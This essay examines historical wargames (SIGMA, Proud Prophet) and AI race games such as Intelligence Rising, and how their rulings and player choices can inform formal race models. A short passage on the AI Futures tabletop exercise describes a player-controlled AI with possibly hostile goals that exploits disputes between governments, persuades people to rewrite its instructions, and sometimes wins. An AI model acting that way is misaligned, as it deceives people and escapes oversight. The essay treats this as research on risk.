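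There is good archival evidence of the games' rules, but the evidence of how people played them is patchier. RAND recorded the whole of the mathematicians' two-week game, but no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings. Accounts of how the political game's players felt come largely from its designers and their colleagues, who wanted others to adopt the game.

### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

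From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran the SIGMA games, in which senior officials played through possible wars in Southeast Asia. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) write that the American teams expected bombing to destroy important targets and lower the morale of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, until the enemy regime crumbled.

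SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players each, according to the archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). The game had two moves, and umpires used their judgement rather than fixed rules to decide the results.

The American teams kept turning to air power, and their opponents kept fighting. After the 1962 game, the team playing the communist side said it had meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. A bomb-damage calculation can't represent this difference, because it estimates the targets destroyed but not how much destruction the enemy will accept. Domestic support also came up in the games. The report on SIGMA I-64 said the American strategy seemed to need strong backing from Congress and the public. In 1966, the umpires thought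 public opinion might matter more than the American team had allowed.

George Ball, the undersecretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. Ball wrote to the secretary of state in 1964 to ask why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games gave air power too little weight. McNamara complained that they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

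Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. The Hoover Institution asked a panel of historians and former officials whether officials had overlooked, dismissed or deliberately concealed the results. In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, its long bombing campaign against North Vietnam. Clodfelter concludes in *Air Power and Limited War* that the campaign contributed little towards Johnson's goal of an independent, stable, non-communist South Vietnam.

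The complaint about air power was still reasonable in 1964. Under free adjudication, bombing worked as well as the umpires thought it would, and an American team decided how much punishment North Vietnam would endure. Clodfelter also says that Johnson's political restrictions limited Rolling Thunder's effectiveness, so supporters of heavier bombing could claim that their plan was never properly tested. Both sides of the dispute could have written down how much damage they expected bombing to do and how quickly North Vietnam could replace its losses. Schneider and Ganz describe arguments about the games, but no attempt to settle them this way.

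SIGMA has the strongest archival record of the three cases. Final reports and a critique survive, and LBJ Library's *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966) alone runs to 286 pages. The records need careful reading. The director of a 1964 game wrote that North Vietnam could probably withstand any air and commando raids that South Vietnam could then carry out. People now quote this as a prediction that American bombing would fail, but the director was writing only about South Vietnamese raids.

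Anyone could have suspected without a game that the Vietnam War would be long, because France had already lost a long war there in 1954. The games made officials defend their plan against an opponent who was trying to beat it. This gave Ball an argument to use inside the government, but he still had too few allies to win it.

### Proud Prophet and limited nuclear war

McNamara had already opposed another game, a superpower crisis exercise that the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to hold under President Kennedy. Schelling had run wargames at RAND and had also studied bargaining through small experiments. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* says those experiments exposed gaps between formal game theory and how people actually play. It adds that the psychologist Morton Deutsch created something like real hostility among volunteers in similar experiments and reached the opposite conclusions.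 Players' choices depend partly on how much they distrust each other, which organisers can change without changing the payoffs.

Schelling got his superpower game two decades later. He discussed it with Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, in November 1981, and the Pentagon began Proud Prophet in June 1983 with Schelling in charge of the umpires. Frank Jones reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*.

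Under NATO's doctrine, the alliance would first defend itself directly, then escalate deliberately, and finally launch a general nuclear attack if nothing else worked. American planners assumed that a limited nuclear strike during deliberate escalation would make the Soviets stop and accept a ceasefire. The Cato Institute's critical analysis *Reagan's Nuclear Defense Strategy* summed up Weinberger's programme as an attempt to make such "escalation control" more likely.

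Several hundred people took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks. The American side used real doctrine and a modified but realistic version of the US nuclear war plan. The Soviet side used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly made the top decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger feared leaks and thought players would behave differently if they knew who was deciding.

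The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against air bases. When NATO's line began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger nuclear weapons against ports and bridges, then strategic weapons against military bases. The strikes on bases also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger then followed the doctrine to its last stage, and the war killed half a billion people in the game.

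Jones takes the Soviet response as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game can't establish that because Americans played the Soviets. It does show that the Pentagon held two incompatible beliefs, which nobody had to reconcile while they were held in separate offices. Its war planners expected a limited strike to bring a ceasefire, but its experts on the Soviet Union answered with massive retaliation once they had to act on Soviet plans.

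Analysts had long known that leaders might lose control of escalation. Averch and Lavin (1965), in *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, used hand-played games to study how political leaders direct their armed forces in a nuclear crisis. Civilian and military agencies had different responsibilities, perceptions and habits, so the forces' actions were often inconsistent with the leaders' decisions. Leaders also adapted their policies poorly to the limits of military command. A model that treats each state as one decision-maker can't produce this failure. Proud Prophet was new mainly because a serving defence secretary made the decisions himself.

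Paul Bracken, who chronicled Proud Prophet, writes that Weinberger and the chairman threw out many strategic concepts immediately afterwards. These included early use of nuclear weapons and "launch on warning", the practice of firing missiles before incoming ones land. If he is right, Proud Prophet is the clearest case here of a game leading officials to correct a doctrine. But the Pentagon has heavily redacted the official report, and the released parts don't include the findings. Jones relies mainly on Bracken's book, a newspaper article and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and was Weinberger's stand-in. This evidence is mostly participants' memories, and participants have reason to remember a game they worked on as important.

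Events later that year count against the most dramatic version of the story. In November 1983, five months after the game began, NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, whose scenario still included "initial limited use of nuclear weapons" (National Security Archive, 2016). Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013) reports that commanders in the exercise asked for limited strikes on 8 November, asked for more late on 9 November when those had failed, and carried out the second wave on the morning of 11 November. NATO's staff could therefore already imagine the outcome that supposedly shocked Weinberger. He may still have changed his mind, since NATO is not the Pentagon and staff officers write such scenarios well in advance.

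Jones says Proud Prophet's catastrophic ending was no aberration, because games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports different results from a game about a war between the United States and China, which its organisers ran 15 times. General nuclear war occurred in three of those runs. The organisers wanted to identify what makes nuclear use more likely, so even that rate reflects the wars they chose to study. Proud Prophet shows one way controlled escalation could fail, but not how likely that failure is.

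### What carries over to AI races

Emery recommends that today's wargames, including those about AI and the future of war, be realistic and make players feel the consequences of their decisions, since he thinks this can lead to restraint. That effect is less certain in an AI race. RAND's players in 1955 all knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but players in an AI game may disagree about whether an advanced system is dangerous at all. Those who fear what a rival would do with one may feel responsible for building one first, so a more realistic game could make them race harder.

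The political lesson of SIGMA transfers more easily. Schneider and Ganz conclude that institutions are likely to ignore, suppress or discredit a game whose results conflict with what they already want. They compare SIGMA with recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which have had far more publicity and included members of Congress and retired generals among the players. Those games indicated that a war would run down American munitions stocks, yet as of 2024 the United States had not increased them in response.

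An AI company whose business depends on staying ahead would have similar reasons to dismiss a game in which racing ended badly. Inviting its executives to play would not be enough to prevent this, since Bundy and LeMay played in the SIGMA games and still rejected the results. It would help if the executives said beforehand which rulings they would accept as fair and which result would make them change their plans.

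## Designing an AI strategy game that can inform a model

A strategy game is a model in which players make the decisions a modeller would otherwise have to write down. The game designer Volko Ruhnke matches a game's victory conditions to a strategy's ends, its rules of play to ways, and its pieces to means. A game can test an assumption in a race model only if its designer lets the players decide what the model assumes. But if the designer leaves everything open, no two sessions will have enough in common to compare.

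### Four kinds of policy game

Bartels (2020) sorted the games that can inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The last column of the table below applies these types to race models.

| Type | Purpose | Possible use for a race model |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop | Have lawyers and officials play out a government takeover of an AI company, then draft a model from the steps they take |
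| Alternative conditions | Compare decisions made in different circumstances | Run one race with research public and another with it hidden |
| Innovation | Find options that break with the status quo | Let a company that has fallen behind try anything, and collect the moves the model lacks |
| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | Check whether companies keep to a safety policy they signed at the start |

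These purposes require different designs. An innovation game needs open moves and varied players, while an alternative-conditions game should keep everything the same except the condition being compared. If a designer attempts both at once and a player invents a new kind of treaty in the session with hidden research, nobody can tell whether the secrecy or the inventive player caused any difference in the outcome. *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame* makes a similar distinction between broad questions, which tend to produce areas for further analysis, and focused ones, which more often produce specific hypotheses.

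### From free role-play to Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types because its designers built it mainly for teaching. It began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined a three-person role-play in Oxford about the future of AI. The session did not end well, according to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*.

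*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game that had almost no rules for two years, and reports more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose roles ranging from presidents to advocacy groups and took any action they could think of, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. A modeller reading the game's log would need to know which actions those were.

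The free games covered so many subjects, from poaching researchers to AI and religion, that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns. They therefore wrote a more structured version in 2019. It had four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, Alphabet and Tencent. (Later sessions sometimes used Microsoft or Baidu.)

In the structured game, each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then decides the outcomes of all the moves together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A team can keep a policy action or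 its research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately.

The designers moved the game online in 2020. They also wrote formal victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses. They reduced the technology tree to two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They added "concerns", which are harmful effects of AI products that teams can try to reduce. At the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which could change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

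In 2023 the game's designers added a policy tree that reflected new research on governing the most advanced AI. A list of policies probably makes the game teach better and its sessions easier to compare. But it also gives government teams ideas they previously had to invent, so a modeller can no longer tell which policies they would have considered on their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study.

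### What each design choice fixes

One early online session shows how easily a game rule can be mistaken for a strategic decision. The American team persuaded China, Alphabet and Tencent to sign a "Singapore Agreement" to stop most work on more capable AI. China had been building up its cyber power, partly through secret moves. This worried the Americans, who told Alphabet that they would ignore research on cyber weapons, even though the agreement forbade it. Alphabet used this opening to publicly pursue human-level AI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China ended up dominating the world.

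That summary leaves out why the players acted as they did. Alphabet's player had wanted to work in secret but did not understand how secret moves worked. The American players were appalled, but they had already used both of their policy actions for that turn, and they didn't think to ask the facilitator for an exception in the two minutes they had. Without these details, a modeller might conclude that companies break treaties openly and that governments let them.

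The two-action limit is meant to make a government's attention scarce, which is realistic, but it allows each government only ten policy actions in a ten-year scenario. The length of a turn also limits how quickly players can react. Intelligence Rising and the Safe/Unsafe race both use simultaneous moves, but a team in Intelligence Rising that sees a rival speed up must wait until the next two-year turn to respond. A game meant to test Fudenberg and Koh's finding about transparency would need much shorter turns, because that finding depends on quick reactions.

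The designer would also need to control what teams know. Some sessions could make all research public and others could hide all of it, so that the designer can compare how fast the companies go. Intelligence Rising lets each team choose whether to hide its research, which is better for finding out when teams want secrecy. Its facilitators thought that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because other teams could see it. Their games cannot confirm this explanation, because players also seemed to think that using cyber power violated fewer norms.

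The choice of teams determines whose reactions come from players and whose come from the facilitator. In the early free-form games, teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. Leaving them out makes sense for a short lesson, but it can hide something a model should include. In about a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, mainly because of the importance of computing power. Taiwan is not one of the four teams, so a modeller interested in chip supplies would probably want to add it. Players have already added a team in one adaptation of Intelligence Rising, *agi development role playing game*, which includes the "AI Alignment Community".

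Intelligence Rising combines open policy actions with a list of research projects. The open actions can reveal moves that a race model lacks. The list mostly reveals how players choose among technologies the designers already had in mind, although Avin and colleagues saw some players propose products and organisations outside it. The technology tree also fixes the pace of progress, which the designers deliberately made faster than they expected real progress to be. They were later surprised by how well it matched events. That match is some evidence for the tree, but the game sessions could not test its pace because players had to accept it.

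Victory conditions can determine whether a race happens at all. An American player in the Singapore session complained that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but did not let everyone win together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cares only about winning under such rules has full enmity (*e* = 1). The same player realised that anyone who cared enough about avoiding a disaster would hardly mind who won, which corresponds to *e* near 0. But the player felt they shouldn't act on this because the game was supposed to be fun and competitive. If a modeller wants to learn how hostile the competitors would be, the designer should describe each team's situation and let the players decide what they want.

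Players in a four-hour workshop know when the game will end, whereas the Safe/Unsafe race ends at random. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe hasty agreements that collapse into conflict "in the closing minutes", which is what game theory predicts when there is no time left to punish cheating. A designer could reduce this effect by ending the session at a random point during the last hour.

Cutting a session much shorter causes other problems. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours. He also said that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails. His team found that players were more creative in person, which matters most if the game's purpose is innovation.

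After a session, Intelligence Rising's facilitators can fill in a form, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. A modeller also needs notes that players write before they see the results. With each action, a team could record its reason, an alternative it rejected and what it expected its rivals to do. Suppose a company skips a safety test. If it expected its rival to skip one too, an inspection scheme might have changed its decision. If it expected the rival to be careful and wanted to get ahead, it might only have used the scheme to choose when to skip the test.

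### The facilitators' study of 43 games

Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the study's 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and AI companies, and usually had 8 to 12 players.

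The facilitators had completed forms for only 17 of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, refreshed the facilitators' memories by giving each of them a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then separately listed their answers to three questions, including what storylines, strategies and behaviour had recurred. Finally, they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters together and agreed on labels.

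The answers about recurring behaviour formed twelve clusters. The table below gives six patterns from them, each with a feature of the game or its players that might help explain it.

| Recurring pattern | What may have contributed |
|---|---|
| Companies race, and put off safety work until the end | Victory conditions reward getting ahead |
| Teams steal AI research, sometimes decisively | Every team has a cyber power score and can act in secret |
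| The side that is losing attacks the leader | The game is implicitly zero-sum, and there is little time left to negotiate |
| Governments react to problems too late | They get two policy actions every two years, and the designers meant companies to outrun passive governments |
| China's government and its technology company act as one team | Mostly Western players share an idea of how China works |
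| Agreements to slow down are rare, and somebody usually cheats | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or defect |

None of these explanations shows that a pattern is false. Governments may really be too slow, and the designers had good reasons to think so. But a modeller who already assumes that governments are slow should not count this game as independent evidence for that assumption.

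The Chinese teams' joint behaviour is better evidence of what players believe, because the facilitators presented them as separate teams and nobody told them to cooperate. Their players still often spent most of the game around the same table. A race model that treats a Chinese company and its government as independent actors therefore conflicts with these players' view of China, which may not be accurate.

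The study reports what experts recall, not measured frequencies. It usually uses terms such as "often", "in most games" and "in quite a few games", and people remember dramatic events more easily than dull ones. Even a perfect count from the 17 forms would leave a wide range for all 43 games. If the losing side attacked in 9 of the 17, the total could be anywhere from 9 to 35, or 21% to 81%. The facilitators also regularly exchanged lessons while running the games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three had worked independently.

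Some of the study's statements depend less on remembering how often something happened. The facilitators write that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although they explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. They would have remembered a team that did. However, some games went better because players paused development before anyone reached that stage. This suggests that a race model should let its actors stop early as well as at the last moment, since people may take the early chance and ignore the late one.

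### Changing one actor in the AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a tabletop exercise in which one player takes the role of the AIs. That player draws the AIs' goals, which may be compatible with human interests, incompatible with them or a mixture. Armstrong and colleagues model unsafe AI only as a probability of disaster, whereas the AI player can exploit a dispute between governments or persuade people to rewrite the AIs' instructions. To represent such actions, a modeller would have to replace the probability with an actor whose aims the others do not know.

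The exercise also has variants that come close to Bartels's alternative-conditions type. In "Plan A", the American government is more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one is, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In "Optimal China", China is the worried and competent government, and it also considers American dominance of AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the AI safety community behave as the players expect them to in reality.

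Someone who had played one session of each reported that humans won easily in the first, because they managed to pause, and that the AIs won easily in the second. The United States had more computing power and international influence and did not share China's fears, so China had little to offer it. China could not even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. The Safe/Unsafe race can't produce this difference because its two companies start in identical positions, so it doesn't matter which of them tries to start a truce.

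One session of each variant cannot establish the explanation. An organiser thought that China's team could have pushed harder for an early deal, and the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence. More sessions with different players could show whether China's position was hopeless or its team played badly. Neither variant tests whether a real government will be as competent as the one in the scenario.

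A game adapted for another field can inherit much from its source. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version that 19 leaders of the animal movement played over four rounds and three hours in September 2025. Both iterations ended in escalation between the United States and China, with animal welfare pushed aside. This may be a sound warning to animal advocates, but it may also reflect the source game, which was about that same rivalry. The organisers said they would make players direct more of their actions at animals if they ran it again.

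### Crisis exercises for officials

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have a narrower format. In October 2025, Girven, writing for RAND's team, reported 52 sessions based on nine crisis scenarios. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions in which players formed a mock National Security Council committee and recommended an American response. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion in these exercises (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The results are mainly advice for the government. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and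 colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and monitoring of how AI spreads, along with playbooks for using these capabilities.

Because the players all advise the same government, these exercises are poorly suited to studying how rivals respond to each other. They could still help a modeller describe that government, for example by showing which options its advisers overlook. RAND also repeats its scenarios, which wargame designers rarely do exactly. If four groups face the same crisis and all recommend the same thing, the result is less likely to be due to one persuasive player.

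Other organisations have tried different formats. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Contrary Research has a five-team race game, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, in which a language model resolves all the moves. Leaving out dice removes one source of variation between sessions, but makes the winner depend heavily on which strategies the language model rates highly.

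### Choosing the players

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. These players understand the options and need less explanation. But the organisers found groups largely by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the players came mostly from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Many race modellers belong to the same circles, so agreement between the game and their models is weaker evidence that the models are right.

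The players for China are a particular weakness of the study. Most participants came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western leaders, although the facilitators were not sure that this made them more accurate. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Yet in one of the study's most striking findings, players portrayed China's government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the facilitators say they became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. A simpler explanation for this portrayal is that people worried about AI safety brought that worry to whichever government they played.

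Role-play may still be better than asking experts to predict what China would do. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices were bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and responded to each other came much closer to the actual decisions. Researchers could check those forecasts against what the real parties had done, which isn't yet possible for a race to transformative AI.

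A designer can at least test how much the choice of players affects the results. Sessions could start from the same situation, with specialists on Chinese politics playing China in some and the usual AI policy researchers playing it in others. If only the second group puts safety first, the modeller should not give the model's Chinese government that preference. An interviewee in War Room said that recruiting such specialists takes effort because organisers have to look beyond the policy and defence circles they already know.

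Even well-chosen players don't face real stakes. They won't lose a company or an election, or die in a war, because of a bad decision in the game. This might make them reckless, and someone who has spent four hours working toward the most advanced AI may want to deploy it just to see what happens. It might also make them more cooperative than real leaders, since they give up nothing real by signing a treaty.

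For this reason, comparing how often players race in different versions of the game is usually more useful to a modeller than the rate in any one version. If similar players race more when research is secret, low stakes alone can't explain the difference, because the stakes were low in both versions. Low stakes could still affect the size of the difference, so the modeller should be more confident that secrecy encourages racing than about how much it does.

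## Finding the formal model hidden in the adjudication rules

Adjudicators' beliefs shape a strategy game, as players' beliefs do. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are "dominant players", although wargamers treat them as impartial controllers. If an adjudicator makes theft easy, for example, players will probably steal more. A modeller who wants to learn from a game therefore needs to know what its adjudicator assumed, and can often write those assumptions down as a formal model.

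### Rigid, free and mixed adjudication

In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow (Epstein 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). Wargamers still call these two methods rigid and free adjudication. Rigid rules can determine a result outright or, as Mouat (2025) notes, leave it to chance at stated odds.

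Mixed or "semi-rigid" adjudication starts from a written rule and lets the adjudicator change the result. Intelligence Rising is mixed in a looser sense: written rules cover research and AI safety, while a facilitator decides the results of policy actions.

In all these methods, the adjudicator takes the current state (*s*) and the teams' moves (*m*) and announces a new state (*s′*). A formal model represents this step as a transition rule, P(*s′* | *s*, *m*), which gives the probability of each new state for every combination of state and moves. A rigid game's rulebook contains the transition rule, but in a free game the adjudicator works out only the parts that a session needs, one ruling at a time, including any rulings that nothing happens.

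Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication for the US Naval War College's games, said at a forum that experts who adjudicate freely still follow rules built up from personal experience (summarised in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). opanalytics.ca's *Rules* also says that free adjudication must have rules, but that they are so complicated that people can hardly write them down.

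A transition rule gives probabilities, so it can allow for a tired facilitator who might rule differently on the same move an hour later. Rulings that depend on something outside the game's official state are harder to model. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes "Senior Officer Present", which presumably means that the highest-ranking person in the room gets their way. To predict those rulings, a modeller would have to include rank in the state.

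### How to recover the rule

An analyst can recover the part of the rule that a session used in six steps:

1. List every ruling.
2. Record the state, the move, the odds and the result.
3. Write an equation or table that would have produced those odds.
4. Ask a second adjudicator to rule on the same moves.
5. Replay the log under other defensible rules.
6. Discard any finding that depends on one ruling.

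The list should include rulings that nobody announced as rulings. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sometimes introduces a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which can change the race as much as a successful theft. Decisions about who finds out what also belong on the list.

Suppose a facilitator ruled on four attempts to steal an AI system, and that the same company was the target in turns 2 and 5:

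| Turn | Attacker's cyber power | Defender's cyber power | Odds of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 70% | Stolen |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% | Failed |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 30% | Failed |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 40% | Failed |

The first three rulings fit an equation in which the odds are 50% plus 10 percentage points for each point of the attacker's advantage. By that equation, the attempt in turn 5 should have had a 70% chance. If the facilitator lowered the odds because the company had improved its security after the first theft, the model's state needs another variable for past thefts. But a modeller can learn nothing about security from the ruling if the facilitator lowered them because a theft so late would have spoiled the ending. The log must therefore include the facilitator's reasons as well as the odds.

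Many equations can fit the same four rulings, so the analyst should treat the recovered rule as a guess about how this facilitator thinks. A second adjudicator who sees the state and the move, but not the first adjudicator's probability or the result, can show how much of the rule is specific to the first. Suppose the first gives a theft a 70% chance of success and the second gives it 50%. If both use the same roll of a hundred-sided die, with low rolls succeeding, their outcomes differ only on rolls from 51 to 70. The second ruling therefore has a 20% chance of changing the outcome, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

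The second adjudicator should have a different background from the first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks, so two facilitators of Intelligence Rising may agree because they share the same assumptions. A security engineer would be a better second judge of thefts than another facilitator.

Having the first adjudicator rule again later also helps, because some of the disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Epstein measured this with language models as adjudicators, using 378 player actions from nine games and the same dice rolls each time. When a model could only adjust the rulebook's odds, ruling again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When the model set the odds itself, ruling again changed 14% to 16%. Using a different model for the second ruling raised the share of changed outcomes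 by only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

The study is a preprint from a researcher affiliated with the project that built the exercise. Human adjudicators may be more or less consistent than language models. Epstein expected adjudicators who start from a rulebook number to vary less, so the useful result is how much less they varied. Consistent rulings can still be wrong if the rulebook's number is wrong.

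The analyst should compare rulings one by one, because totals can hide large changes. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successful actions changed by only 8. The spread of the panel members' odds did not predict which rulings would change, so an analyst can't save time by checking only the rulings on which a panel disagreed.

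Replaying a log is harder when the players are people. If a theft succeeds in the original game but fails in the replay, the players' later moves in the log respond to a situation that doesn't occur in the replay. Epstein could replay whole games because a script fixed all the players' moves in advance. With real players, the analyst can follow the log only until the first changed outcome that matters to the players, and must then bring them back or leave the rest of that branch blank.

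The analyst should choose the alternative rules before seeing which findings they would overturn. Yanoschik, writing for the US Army about when people should overrule a computer simulation, similarly wants the procedure settled before the event and every change recorded openly.

One of the four findings from Epstein's exercise depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time the same adjudicator made those rulings again. This is unsurprising, because if each ruling independently had a 15% chance of changing, all 15 would stay the same only about 9% of the time (0.85<sup>15</sup>).

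At the Naval War College forum, Reid Pauly described one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons. The team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan, and the strike went ahead although the team never got the chance to order it. A participant in the forum suggested that the game's mechanics might have caused the strike, and that the organisers should have asked the team to confirm it. An analyst should discard the finding that the team chose nuclear war, because it depends on that ruling, but can keep the finding that the team was willing to draft the plan, which no ruling affected.

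### The safety dice in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has a written rule for how the race ends. Each team that builds the most advanced AI in the game rolls separately for whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If *n* teams each have a chance *p* of building a safe system, the chance that all are safe is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented *p* of 0.7, that is 0.70 for one team, 0.49 for two and 0.34 for three.

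Under this rule, crowded races would be more dangerous even if each team were exactly as careful as a lone developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, crowded races are more dangerous because teams take fewer precautions. Players who see three teams finish together and cause a disaster may conclude that crowded races are dangerous, but the dice provide no evidence that crowding makes teams take fewer precautions.

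Other defensible rules give quite different results:

| Rule | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rolls, and any failure spoils the outcome | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.5 between teams' results | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| One roll for everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Separate rolls, but teams share safety research, which raises each team's chance to 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
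| Separate rolls, and one safe system is enough | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The second row assumes that half the time a single roll decides the result for every team, and otherwise the teams roll separately. With a correlation of *r*, the chance that every system is safe is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Correlation raises this chance because failures happen together, so fewer races contain at least one failure.

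Sharing research helps by making each system more likely to be safe. Two teams that share are slightly safer than one team working alone if sharing raises each team's chance of building a safe system to 0.85. Three teams would each need a chance of about 0.89 to match the lone team. The last row assumes that a safe system could contain an unsafe one, in which case more teams improve the outcome.

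Choosing between these rules is mostly a technical question that players can't settle, but the frequent thefts in the game are a reason not to use fully separate rolls. A stolen copy would presumably have the same flaws as the original, unless the thief changed it heavily. If the thief and the victim each roll for safety, one flaw is counted as two independent risks.

The facilitators also used somewhat different methods to decide how safe an advanced system was. Small differences matter more when several teams finish. If one facilitator typically gave each team a 0.8 chance of having a safe system and another gave 0.6, all three systems in a game with three finishers would be safe 51% of the time under the first facilitator and 22% under the second.

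The rules also partly explain the finding that several teams often finish together. With two-year turns, a team that is a few months ahead may finish in the same turn as its rival. The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough that lets several teams attempt the final step at once. Players themselves decided how much safety research to do and whether to deploy, so those choices, including their unwillingness to delay over safety concerns, are better evidence for a race model.

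### Were governments slow, or did the game make them slow?

The finding that governments react too late is partly circular, because the designers meant companies to outrun any government that did not act early. A small calculation can show whether players could have avoided the result. Suppose companies create two new problems each turn, while a government has two policy actions per turn, each with a 60% chance of solving one problem. A government that uses both actions on these problems every turn solves an average of 1.2 a turn, so after five turns it has an average of four unsolved problems. Governments would fall behind on average under these rules whatever the players chose, so the finding is not evidence about how players make decisions.

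Now suppose a licensing law passed in the first turn would halve the number of new problems. A government could then keep up by passing it, so falling behind would result from the players' choices. An analyst can run this test on a real game's log by looking for the best strategy the government could have followed against the companies' recorded moves. If the government would have fallen behind even with that strategy, the rules produced the finding.

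Governments in Intelligence Rising did have a way out, because they could act early. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that even proactive policies often weren't proactive enough. The players may have proposed weak policies, or the facilitators may have given strong ones low odds of success. A log of each policy and its odds would help distinguish these explanations.

The rules explain less about what governments spent their actions on. Some government players worked on misinformation and data governance while companies were already pursuing the most advanced AI. American teams sometimes used their actions only to improve their chances in the next election. In some games, governments acted strongly on safety early, then turned to other goals. A race model could include these shifts in attention, although the game probably encouraged some of them by introducing problems only after companies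 had released products. Teams also usually had two or three people and an afternoon to think, which may partly explain the finding that governments lacked new ideas.

Several of the study's other findings also combine rules with choices:

| Finding | What the rules fixed | What players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China, which often helps China | American attempts had to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress | Whether and when to try |
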